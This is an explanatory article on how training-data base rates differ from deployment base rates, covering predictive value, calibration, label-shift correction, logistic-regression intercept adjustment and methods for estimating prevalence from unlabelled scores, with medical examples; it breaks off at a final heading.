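# Base rates learned from training data and the reliability of AI systems in deployment

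## What a base rate is and how training data can misstate it

A base rate is the share of cases in a population that belong to a given class. If 10 of every 1,000 women who attend a screening clinic have breast cancer, the base rate there is 1%. Doctors call it prevalence, and statisticians call it the prior because it describes what one can say about a case before seeing any evidence. The base rate depends on the population, so another clinic may have quite a different one even if it uses the same test or program.

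AI systems learn base rates without anyone stating them. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers train it on past cases, and the proportions of different classes among those cases influence its later output. The share of a class in the training examples is its training base rate, and its share among the cases the system receives in use is its deployment base rate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives the two rates separate symbols and allows that the deployment rate may be unknown. If the two rates differ, a system that did well in testing can raise mostly false alarms in use, or understate a danger, even though the program has not changed and the cases in each class look the same as before.

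### Measures of a detector, in counts

Suppose a spam filter checks 1,000 messages, of which 100 are spam. It flags 90 of the 100 spam messages, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 90%. It also flags 90 of the 900 legitimate messages, so its false positive rate is 10%. (Medical papers usually report specificity instead, the share of legitimate messages that pass, which here is 810 of 900, or 90%.) Of the 180 messages flagged, 90 are spam, so the filter's positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is 50%. Machine-learning papers call this precision.

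Sensitivity is calculated only from spam and the false positive rate only from legitimate mail, so neither changes when the proportion of spam changes. The positive predictive value does change with that proportion because it is calculated from both groups. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a protocol for testing AI on prostate biopsies, states that a published predictive value reflects the prevalence in the evaluation dataset, regardless of the prevalence among patients at large.

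Most detectors first compute a score, often a probability, and act only when the score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the spam filter flags a message that scores 0.6 but not one that scores 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3, it flags both. A lower threshold catches more spam but also flags more legitimate mail. The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

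Scores can be good in two separate ways. Discrimination is how well they rank true cases above the rest. Its usual measure, AUC, is the share of random pairs of one spam and one legitimate message in which the spam message has the higher score. A filter that ranks 92 of every 100 pairs correctly has an AUC of 0.92, while coin-tossing would give 0.5. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match what happens. Of 100 messages that the filter rates at 20%, about 20 should turn out to be spam. Halving every probability would ruin the filter's calibration but leave its ranking intact. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives an example from medicine. A model from a hospital where 10% of patients develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may give risk estimates that are too low at a hospital where 20% do, even if it still ranks patients as well as before.

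### One detector, three populations

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in every deployment. The table shows its results for three groups of 1,000 cases.

| Base rate | True cases | True cases flagged | Non-cases flagged | All flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500 | 450 | 50 | 500 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 180 | 50% |
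| 1 in 100 | 10 | 9 | 99 | 108 | 8.3% |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of true cases falls from 500 to 10 while the number of false alarms only doubles, so a flag is much less likely to be correct. A team that tested the detector on the first group would report that nine in ten flags are correct, but its customers in the third group would find that only one in twelve is.

The bottom row is close to the textbook figures for mammography. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* assumes a sensitivity of 90%, a false positive rate of 9% and a base rate of 1%, which gives a positive predictive value of about 9%. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, cite a calculation by Germany's public health institute for rapid coronavirus tests with 80% sensitivity and a 2% false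 positive rate. If 5 people in 10,000 are infected, the test finds 4 of them and wrongly flags about 200 others, so 2% of positive results are correct. If 1,000 are infected, it finds 800 and wrongly flags 180, so 81.6% of positive results are correct.

The same is true of AI detectors. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 11 teams submitted programs to find early cancerous changes in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lower gullet that raises the risk of cancer. The hidden test set held 3,232 images with such changes and 23,176 without, so about 12% were positive. The organisers also resampled it 1,000 times at one positive image to a hundred normal ones, the ratio they expect in routine surveillance. At a threshold that catches 90% of the positive images, the winning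 program had a positive predictive value of 32% on the full set and 3.5% at the realistic ratio, or about 28 false alarms for each true finding. Its AUC on the full set was a respectable 0.92, but the AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a reader who saw only that figure could not tell how common the false alarms would be.

For rare conditions, the false positive rate affects the positive predictive value far more than sensitivity does. In the bottom row of the table, perfect sensitivity would raise the positive predictive value only from 8.3% to 9.2%, whereas a false positive rate of 1% would raise it to about 48%. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* reports test results for a program that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. On one dataset, the program found 58.3% of cases and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the other recordings. On another, it was far more sensitive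 but less specific. If the base rate were 2% in both, the positive predictive value would be higher on the first dataset (63%) than on the second (53%).

### Where the mismatch comes from

Developers often choose the proportion of each class in the training data. A model that sees only 10 positive examples among 1,000 has little to learn from, so they balance the data (equal numbers of each class) or enrich it (extra positives). Jaspers and colleagues describe artificial balancing as typical for detectors of rare findings. *Routine Laboratory-Based Machine Learning for Discriminating Multiple Myeloma from Clinical Mimickers* shows how enrichment raises a model's positive predictive value, which was 93% in a group of patients of whom 48.1% had myeloma, a blood cancer. The projected value is 43% in a general haematology clinic, at a base rate of 5%, and 13% in the general population, at a base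 rate of 1%.

Even when training data accurately reflected their source, a change of place or time can make the base rate in deployment differ from the one in the data. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) lists season and geography among the common causes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a screening tool that learned from patients during a dengue outbreak. Once the outbreak is over, the tool may diagnose dengue too often and overlook colds and influenza.

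Selective recording distorts the count before any developer sees it. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that doctors biopsy a skin lesion only if it looks suspicious, so a collection of biopsied lesions does not represent lesions in general. Missed diagnoses can distort the count in the other direction, by making a disease look rarer than it is. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding*, a study of some two million British patient records, acknowledges that patients with an undiagnosed rare disease enter the data as non-cases.

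Models that learn from writing can also misjudge base rates because people don't mention things as often as they happen. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) uses the usual term for this gap, reporting bias, and explains that obvious events are rarely worth communicating. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) repeats the standard example, that the phrase "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe".

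A developer who balanced a dataset on purpose knows the ratio before and after, and can use Bayes' theorem to correct for the change once the deployment base rate is also known. Errors from incomplete records or text are harder to correct, because counts from these sources look like base rates but aren't, and there is usually little in the data to show how large the error is.

### Two problems that resemble a wrong base rate

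Suppose a model estimates the chance that a mole is malignant, and half the moles in its training data were malignant. It then assesses a mole whose features are equally common among malignant and harmless moles. These features carry no information about malignancy, so a model that has learned its training data well gives the training base rate, 50%. In a clinic where one mole in a hundred is malignant, the correct estimate is 1%, and the model is wrong because its training data had a different base rate.

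People produce similar numbers for another reason. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 people the reverse. Both groups read the same five sketches and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer. By Bayes' theorem, the odds in the second group should have been more than five times those in the first, but the average estimates were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second. When participants had no sketch, they correctly answered 30% and 70%. When they read a sketch written to give no evidence of profession, the median answer in both groups was 50%. The participants knew the base rate but largely stopped using it once they had a sketch to read, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

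Medical training offers limited protection against errors with base rates. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced physicians were given the base rate, sensitivity and false positive rate of a screening test and estimated the chance of colon cancer after a positive result. Their answers ranged from 1% to 99%; the correct answer was about 5%. When another 24 physicians received the same facts as counts of people, 16 found the correct answer. In the recent study by Hefter and colleagues, 30 physicians and 56 students worked through eight such problems with the figures in percentages. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of participants answered incorrectly, though the marking was strict, with half the problems requiring the exact figure. The physicians did not score significantly better than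 the students on a measure that combined correctness with confidence, but specialists and senior physicians outscored junior ones.

In all these experiments the evidence was correct and the mistake was in interpreting it, so better training data would not have helped. When the detector in the bottom row of the table flags a case, there is an 8.3% chance that it is a true case. A doctor who takes the flag to mean a 90% chance has mistaken the detector's sensitivity for its positive predictive value.

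When class frequencies change but the cases within each class look the same as before, researchers call the change label shift, or prevalence shift in medicine. The cases within a class can also come to look different. Castro and colleagues call this manifestation shift when a disease has different effects on the body. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses the broader term conditional shift, which also covers tumours that look different because of a change of scanner. The detector's sensitivity and false positive rate may then change, in which case the table above no longer applies. Castro and colleagues note that knowing the class frequencies at the new site is enough to correct a prevalence shift, but that correcting a manifestation shift requires strong assumptions about how the appearance has changed.

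Of the three faults, only the wrong base rate comes from the proportions in the training set, and different proportions would have produced a different output. A model's outdated picture of a disease also comes from its training data, but correct proportions would not have fixed it. Base-rate neglect is an error by the person reading the output and would occur even with a perfect model.

People who neglect base rates do, however, lose a safeguard against tools that misstate them. Someone who remembers that dengue is very rare in Europe can discount a tool that keeps reporting it. von Felten and colleagues tested this with 46 lay participants and two models trained on simulated symptoms of colds, influenza and dengue. One model learned from equal numbers of each disease, and the other from data in which about 90% of cases were dengue. Participants read how common each disease was, diagnosed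 60 fictitious patients with each model, and could revise every answer after seeing its advice. At first they chose dengue less often than the common cold, as they should. Compared with advice from the balanced model, advice from the dengue-heavy model doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold. As the trials went on, they also chose dengue more often before seeing the advice.

The study is small, and its designers made half of the advice wrong, so the effect may be a different size with a real tool. It also found that when participants' first answer was wrong and the model's was right, they switched to the right answer an average of 55% of the time with the balanced model but only 12% with the dengue-heavy one.

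## What a changed base rate does to a prediction

Bayes' theorem is simplest to apply here in terms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.90 equals odds of 9 to 1, and a probability of 0.01 equals odds of 1 to 99. For a case with features x, such as the words of an email or the pixels of an X-ray, the theorem gives one probability for each class:

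P(positive given x) = P(x given positive) × P(positive) ÷ P(x)

P(negative given x) = P(x given negative) × P(negative) ÷ P(x)

P(x), the overall frequency of those features, is the same in both lines. Dividing the first line by the second cancels it:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the base rate written as odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times as common the features are among positive cases as among negative ones. The posterior odds are the odds that the case is positive, given its features.

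A classifier that has learned its training data well gives the posterior probability for the population those data came from. Its output therefore combines the evidence in the case with the training base rate.

Suppose a model learned from equal numbers of positive and negative cases and gives a new case a 0.90 probability of being positive. The posterior odds are 9 to 1 and the prior odds were 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 9. In a clinic where one patient in a hundred is positive, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying these odds by 9 gives 1 to 11, which is a probability of 1 in 12, or 0.083.

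This is also the positive predictive value of the detector described earlier at a base rate of 1 in 100, because its 90% sensitivity and 10% false positive rate give a flag a likelihood ratio of 9 too.

More training on the same data would not correct for a changed base rate. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) uses an artificial problem simple enough that the best possible classifier can be calculated exactly. That classifier is calibrated when the classes are equally common, but its predictions need correcting when one class rises to 80% of cases. If it gives a case a 0.50 probability of belonging to that class, the corrected probability is 0.80.

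### The correction and what it assumes

The calculation above used the same likelihood ratio in the clinic as in the training data. This is valid under label shift, when only the class frequencies differ. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) states the assumption as p(x|y) = q(x|y) for every set of features x and every class y, where p refers to the training data and q to deployment. The paper also requires that every class found in deployment occur in the training data. A model trained without any cases of dengue has not learned which features indicate dengue, and adjusting the class frequencies cannot correct for this.

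The assumption that only the class frequencies have changed is safest when the developer caused the shift. Discarding nine in ten negative examples at random changes the class frequencies, but the remaining negatives are still typical of all negatives. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) describes this kind of over-representation of a rare class as an even more frequent source of label shift than a real change in how common a disease is. The assumption can also be reasonable for natural changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) gives the example of identifying species from photographs, where a species looks the same but its frequency depends on the place and the time of year.

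Under this assumption, Elkan (2001) proved in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a probability that is correct at one base rate can be converted into the correct probability at any other. The proof uses only the ratio of the two likelihoods, which can be calculated from the classifier's output and the training base rate. The likelihoods themselves, such as how common one particular X-ray is among people with pneumonia, would be hard to estimate. The result holds for any type of classifier.

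Sipka and colleagues derive the same correction from Bayes' theorem for several classes. It multiplies the model's probability for each class by that class's deployment rate divided by its training rate, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1. The table uses invented figures to apply this to a model that was trained on equal numbers of cases of three diseases and is now used to diagnose a patient in a country where dengue is rare.

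| Disease | Model's probability | Training rate | Deployment rate | Product | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.20 | 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.420 | 0.69 |
| Influenza | 0.20 | 1/3 | 0.29 | 0.174 | 0.28 |
| Dengue | 0.60 | 1/3 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.03 |

The patient's symptoms are still three times as likely with dengue as with a cold, but colds are seventy times as common as dengue, so a cold becomes the most likely diagnosis.

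The correction requires an accurate deployment rate and a model probability that is right for the training population. Users may not know the deployment rate and may have to estimate it from cases without labels. The model's probability may also be wrong. Suppose an over-confident model gives 0.99 to cases of which only 90% were positive in its balanced training data. At a deployment base rate of 1 in 100, the correction turns odds of 99 to 1 into even odds, giving a probability of 50% when the true figure is 8.3%. This kind of over-confidence is common. Sipka and colleagues report it for neural networks, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes it for classifiers more generally. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) therefore recommends calibrating a model on held-out training data before adapting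 it to new class frequencies.

### Logistic regression and its intercept

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition, so the log of the posterior odds is the log of the likelihood ratio plus the log of the prior odds. A new base rate therefore adds the same constant to the log-odds of every case. If the share of positives falls from one half to one in a hundred, the constant is the natural logarithm of 1/99, or about −4.60. A score of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.20. Adding −4.60 gives −2.40, which converts back to a probability of 0.083.

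Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, calculates log-odds directly. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a fixed number called the intercept. A change in class frequencies shifts all log-odds by the same amount, so if the model has the right form, the weights stay correct and only the intercept needs adjusting.

Epidemiologists rely on this when they run case-control studies, in which they recruit patients with a disease and a separate sample of people without it, usually in proportions far from those in the population. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, brought the method to political science. They had 303,814 records of pairs of countries, one for each pair and year since the Second World War, and only 1,042 of the pairs were at war. Their proposal was to keep all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs,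 fit the regression as usual, and then subtract the following from the intercept:

ln[ (1 − τ)/τ × ȳ/(1 − ȳ) ]

Here τ is the share of wars in the full population and ȳ is their share in the sample. With equal numbers of wars and peaceful pairs in the sample, the amount to subtract is about 5.67. If the uncorrected model gives a pair a 50% probability of war, the corrected probability is 0.34%, which is the frequency of war in the full data. King and Zeng estimate that sampling this way can save researchers up to 99% of the non-fixed costs of collecting a new variable.

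The method requires the researcher to sample at random within each class. King and Zeng describe a study that fails this requirement by comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random selection of Americans who do not have the disease. The patients also differ from the others in having sought care, found a specialist and taken the right tests, and changing the intercept does not remove those differences. If the regression has the wrong form, the correction is somewhat less robust than weighting each example during fitting. King and Zeng also show that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events when it has few of them to learn from, even in a representative sample. That error affects the other coefficients as well as the intercept and needs its own correction.

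With other classifiers, the training proportions may affect more than a constant. Elkan found that they have little effect on how a decision tree grows but a large effect on how the algorithm then prunes it. If all classes but one are rare, the tree algorithm C4.5 often prunes the tree to a single node, which assigns every case to the common class. The correction cannot help then, because the pruned tree no longer distinguishes between cases. Balancing the training data can therefore be worthwhile even though it makes the probabilities wrong, provided someone corrects them later.

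### What moves and what stays the same

Under label shift, sensitivity, the false positive rate and the AUC stay the same, as in the earlier examples. Lipton and colleagues prove this for the first two measures. Their result holds for any fixed program, accurate or not, because its output depends on the class only through the features, and the distribution of features within each class hasn't changed.

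The table shows a detector that learned from balanced data and flags cases with an uncorrected score above 0.5.

| Measure | Half of cases positive | 1 in 100 positive |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 9 | 9 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 8.3% |
| True probability for a case with a score of 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.083 |
| Best threshold for the score if both errors cost the same | 0.50 | 0.99 |

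Correcting the probabilities does not change the AUC either. In a two-class problem, the correction multiplies the odds of every case by the same number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Someone who compares models by AUC alone therefore cannot tell that a correction is missing. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* makes the more general point that the AUC measures how well a model would do if it were ideally calibrated, however well calibrated it actually is.

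### The threshold follows from the costs of the errors

Let A be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed case, and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. If a case has probability p of being positive, flagging it costs (1 − p) × A on average, and letting it pass costs p × M. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × A is less than p × M, which is the same as

p > A ÷ (A + M)

If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05. The base rate does not appear in the formula, so a user who works with corrected probabilities can keep one threshold everywhere. The threshold for uncorrected scores has to change with the base rate. For a model that learned from balanced data and now works at a base rate of 1 in 100, a corrected probability of 0.05 corresponds to an original score of 0.84. The patient with a score of 0.90 and a true probability of 8.3% is above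 that threshold, so flagging the patient is right, although the flag will probably be a false alarm.

People who keep the usual threshold of 0.5 on the uncorrected score are choosing, perhaps without meaning to, how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. In the same clinic, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.01. A threshold of 0.01 is best only if missing one case is as bad as raising 99 false alarms. That may be sensible for a deadly, treatable cancer, but it is hard to justify for a spam filter.

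Elkan's version of the formula also accounts for the costs or benefits of correct decisions. In his example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one, because it annoys the customer. Approving a payment earns the bank 2% of its value if it is honest and loses all of it if it is fraudulent. For a payment of $100, the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud is above about 15%. For a payment of $1,000, the threshold is below 4%, so the bank should refuse many large payments that are very probably honest. With a threshold that low, an error in the base rate can easily change the decision.

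A model doesn't need to be well calibrated everywhere to support such decisions. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* shows that, with a fixed base rate and fixed costs, it is enough for the true probability to be above the threshold whenever the stated one is, and below it otherwise. If the base rate is uncertain, the model has to be reliable over a wider range. For the balanced model with a threshold of 0.05 for the corrected probability, the matching original score is 0.50 at a base rate of 5% and 0.84 at 1%. A hospital that knows only that its base rate is between 1% and 5% therefore needs reliable scores from 0.50 to 0.84.

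### Diagnosis and prognosis respond differently

Whether label shift is a fair assumption depends largely on whether the class causes the features or the features cause the class. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses the example of a program that reads handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, so the class causes the features. The correction requires that each digit look the same when the frequencies shift, and there is no reason for the shape of a seven to change because people start to write more of them.

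In other tasks the features cause the outcome, as when high cholesterol contributes to later heart attacks. If a clinic starts to see more patients with high cholesterol, heart attacks become more common among them overall, but the risk at each cholesterol level should stay the same. Statisticians use the term covariate shift for a change in how often the features occur that leaves the probability of the outcome given the features unchanged. The base rate changes here too, but the model's predictions need no correction.

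*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) examines how medical predictions are affected when a clinic's mix of patients changes. It defines a change in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the process that leads from causes to effects stays fixed. Diagnosis usually predicts a cause from its effects, since diseases produce symptoms. A change in case mix then damages calibration but doesn't affect discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients by risk. Prognosis usually predicts an effect from its causes. A perfectly calibrated prognostic model stays calibrated, but its discrimination changes because it depends on how much patients differ in risk. If everyone at a clinic has nearly the same risk, no model can rank them well.

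Van Amsterdam tested part of this on a published collection of heart disease models, using 1,170 checks of 342 models on new groups of patients. The relative change in AUC between the original study and the later check had 8.2 times as much variance among prognostic models as among diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). This agrees with the theory, but only 16 of the checks concerned diagnostic models. The collection also had no usable figures on calibration, so that part of the prediction remains untested there.

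Real models seldom fit either pattern exactly. A diagnostic model may include age, which contributes to many diseases but isn't a symptom of them. In van Amsterdam's example of predicting lung cancer from yellow fingers, smoking causes both, so a change in the number of smokers can change both calibration and discrimination. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that covariate shift can hold for a full set of features but not for a simplified version of them. A prognostic model that omits an important risk factor may therefore become miscalibrated at a clinic where that factor is more common.

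Sensitivity and specificity are only approximately independent of prevalence. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat them as stable for practical purposes but acknowledges exceptions. The exceptions can be large. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites an exercise test for coronary artery disease with a likelihood ratio of 17.0 in people whose systolic blood pressure was 100–140 and 3.8 in those with higher pressure. At a base rate of 10%, a positive test would mean a 65% chance of disease in the first group and 30% in the second.

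The same article reports a review of 23 meta-analyses, in about a third of which prevalence was significantly associated with sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled data, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose. One likely reason is that many diseases are a matter of degree. Where high blood pressure is common, for example, many people without the diagnosis are just below the threshold, and a test easily misclassifies them as having it. If specificity improves as a disease becomes rarer, the standard correction will lower probabilities too much when a model moves from a specialist hospital to general screening.

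When the classes are easy to tell apart, correcting for a changed base rate may have little effect, as Dockès and colleagues note. For example, a score of 0.999999 from a model trained on balanced classes is still about 0.9999 after correction to a base rate of 1 in 100. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that in the extreme case, where the features completely determine the class, label shift and covariate shift can hold at once.

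### When the correction does harm

In one of van Amsterdam's examples, a model that uses age and diabetes to predict cardiovascular events over ten years moves from a general practice to a diabetes clinic. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the correction can go wrong. Suppose the ten-year risk is 20% for people with diabetes and 5% for everyone else, and that 10% of patients at the practice have diabetes, so the base rate there is 6.5%. At the clinic everyone has diabetes, so the base rate is 20%.

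The model correctly gives each clinic patient a risk of 20%. An analyst who notices that the base rate has roughly tripled and applies the correction will raise that figure to 47%, which is too high because it counts diabetes twice, once as a feature of the patient and again as the reason for the higher base rate. Doctors who relied on the corrected figure might prescribe drugs to many people who did not need them. If diabetes is the model's only feature, its AUC also falls from 0.61 at the practice to 0.50 at the clinic, with or without the correction, because all clinic patients get the same score.

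Comparing the model's average prediction with the known base rate would have prevented the mistake. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) adjusts predictions only when the two differ, and at the diabetes clinic both are 20%. Under label shift, the balanced model's average would be far above the true rate of 1%. The comparison can miss errors in opposite directions, because they can cancel out in the average. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) cites two dementia models that underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones in a new group of patients, even after researchers had refitted the intercept. The models were developed in a younger population, and the link between dementia and factors such as weight and cholesterol varies with age.

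The recorded base rate can also change while the disease stays equally common. Swaminathan and colleagues imagine a cancer recurrence model from one hospital that is miscalibrated at a second, where pathologists evaluate samples differently. Investigators at the second hospital recalibrate the model for their own patients. If that hospital then adopts the first one's way of evaluating samples, the original model becomes the better choice there.

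## Estimating the base rate in deployment without labels

The correction formula requires the deployment base rate, which users often do not know. A hospital that installs a pneumonia detector soon has thousands of new X-rays and a score for each, but confirmed diagnoses may take months to arrive. Several methods estimate the base rate from the scores alone, a task researchers call quantification. *Fisher Consistency for Prior Probability Shift* (Tasche, 2017) traces solutions to this task back to work by Gart and Buck in 1966.

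### Adjusting the count of positives

The obvious method, counting the cases that the model flags, can give an estimate far from the true base rate. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate examines 1,000 cases, of which 50 are true. It flags 45 of these and 95 of the other 950, or 140 in all. The estimate is therefore 14%, when the true rate is 5%.

A count is right only if false alarms and missed cases are equal in number, which for this detector happens at a base rate of 50%. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, describe the count as inheriting the classifier's bias, so it is too high if the classifier tends to produce more false alarms than missed cases, and too low if it tends to produce fewer.

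In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a pneumonia model is trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease, and in January it starts to flag 5% of patients. The true rate is probably higher than 5%, because a model trained at such a low base rate will classify doubtful cases as negative. If the model has a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, it would flag about 0.1% of patients at the training base rate. A flag rate of 5% would then mean that about 10% of patients have pneumonia.

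The repair follows from writing the flag rate as the sum of its two sources:

flag rate = sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Solving for the base rate gives the adjusted count:

base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For the detector that flags 14% of cases, the formula gives (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. Developers measure the sensitivity and the false positive rate on labelled cases kept out of training. Under label shift both rates stay the same, so the formula needs no labels from deployment. Chance can still produce an impossible answer. If the detector flags only 8% of a small sample, the formula gives −2.5%, which users normally replace with zero.

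### Several classes

With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives one equation for each class. Developers first build a confusion matrix, which records how often the model gives each answer to cases of each true class. The table shows an invented example for a model that distinguishes three diseases. The last column shows how often the model would give each diagnosis if 70% of patients had a cold, 29% influenza and 1% dengue.

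| Model's diagnosis | Patients with a cold | Patients with influenza | Patients with dengue | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 80% | 20% | 10% | 61.9% |
| Influenza | 15% | 70% | 10% | 30.9% |
| Dengue | 5% | 10% | 80% | 7.2% |

A clinic would see only the last column, in which dengue appears seven times as common as it is. The bottom row gives the equation 0.072 = 0.05 × colds + 0.10 × influenza + 0.80 × dengue, and the other rows give two more. Solving all three recovers the true rates of 70% colds, 29% influenza and 1% dengue. Lipton and colleagues solve for the ratio of each class's deployment rate to its training rate, because the correction formula multiplies by that ratio.

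The equations must have only one solution, which means the confusion matrix must be invertible. If the model gave the same mix of diagnoses to patients with colds and patients with influenza, every split between the two diseases would produce the same counts, so it would be impossible to calculate the true split from them. Lipton and colleagues note that the condition typically holds when a model predicts each class more often for its own members than for members of any other class. The model doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, and developers can check the condition on labelled data before deployment.

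Lipton and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the squared error of the estimated ratios. The bound shrinks as the labelled and unlabelled samples grow, and it is inversely proportional to σ², where σ measures how well the model separates the classes. If the model cannot tell two classes apart, σ is zero and the method fails. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the training share of the rarest class, so a rare class weakens the guarantee even when the model makes no errors.

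### Expectation-maximisation

The adjusted count treats a score of 0.51 and a score of 0.99 alike, since both are flags at a threshold of 0.5. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed a method that uses the scores themselves. It is a case of expectation-maximisation, a general statistical technique for data with missing information, which here is the true class of each new case. The steps are:

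1. Take the training base rate as the first guess.
2. Correct the model's probability for every new case as if the guess were the deployment base rate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities, and use the average as the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose a model trained on balanced data scores 14 of 100 new cases at 0.90 and the other 86 at 0.10. The table shows the first three rounds and the final result.

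| Round | Guess | Corrected probability for the 14 | Corrected probability for the 86 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 10% | 21.2% |
| 2 | 21.2% | 70.8% | 2.9% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 56.0% | 1.5% | 9.2% |
| Final | 5.0% | 32.1% | 0.6% | 5.0% |

The first average is too high because the model's scores assume a base rate of 50%. A lower guess reduces every probability, which reduces the next average, and this repeats until the guess and the average agree. The guess is 5.3% after ten rounds and eventually settles at 5%. Each round raises the likelihood, which is the probability of the new data if the guess were true. The method also corrects the probabilities for individual cases. For example, a patient with a score of 0.90 has a 32% chance of being a true case.

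The result equals the adjusted count because this model gives only two scores. A real model's scores vary more, and expectation-maximisation can use the difference between a weak positive and a strong one.

Expectation-maximisation needs calibrated probabilities. If an over-confident model gave the same 100 cases scores of 0.99 and 0.01, it would settle at about 13% instead of 5%. The adjusted count would still give 5%, because it relies on measured error rates and does not treat the scores as probabilities. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* adds that the probability of every class has to be right, not only that of the most likely one. Saerens and colleagues ran simulations with neural networks trained on balanced data. When the true rate was 10%, expectation-maximisation gave an average estimate of 14.7% and the confusion matrix method gave 18.1%. Both estimates erred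 towards the training base rate of 50%.

Tasche's 2017 paper tests whether such methods would give exactly the right base rate if applied to the whole population. Under label shift, the adjusted count and expectation-maximisation both pass, but CDE-Iterate, another iterative method in use at the time, fails, so it might give the wrong base rate even with an unlimited number of cases.

### The implicit prior

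Expectation-maximisation and the correction formula both divide by the training base rate, which isn't always known. A company that rents access to a model may never learn what data the model was trained on, and no count of labelled cases exists for a language model trained on general text. Analysts can instead use an implicit prior, the base rate implied by the model's behaviour, which they estimate from its average predictions.

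If a model is calibrated for a population, its average prediction there equals the base rate. Its average prediction on a representative sample of the training population therefore recovers the training base rate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* cites evidence that expectation-maximisation works better when the average prediction on held-out data replaces the recorded class frequencies, even when those frequencies are known. If the model generally predicts a class too often, the held-out average reflects this, so dividing by that average removes some of the excess.

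The average score depends on which cases are chosen. In the example with 100 new cases, it was 21.2%, which is neither the training base rate (50%) nor the deployment base rate (5%). An analyst who treated that average as the implicit prior would start the correction from the wrong prior.

For a miscalibrated model, the average score is only a proxy, even on the right cases. Suppose a training fault halves the odds behind every score of the balanced model, so that 0.90 becomes 0.82 and 0.10 becomes 0.05. The model then behaves exactly as if it had learned from data with a base rate of one in three, but its average score on balanced data is 44%. Conversely, an over-confident model that gives half the balanced cases 0.99 and the other half 0.01 averages exactly 50%, although its individual probabilities are wrong.

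### How uncertain the estimates are

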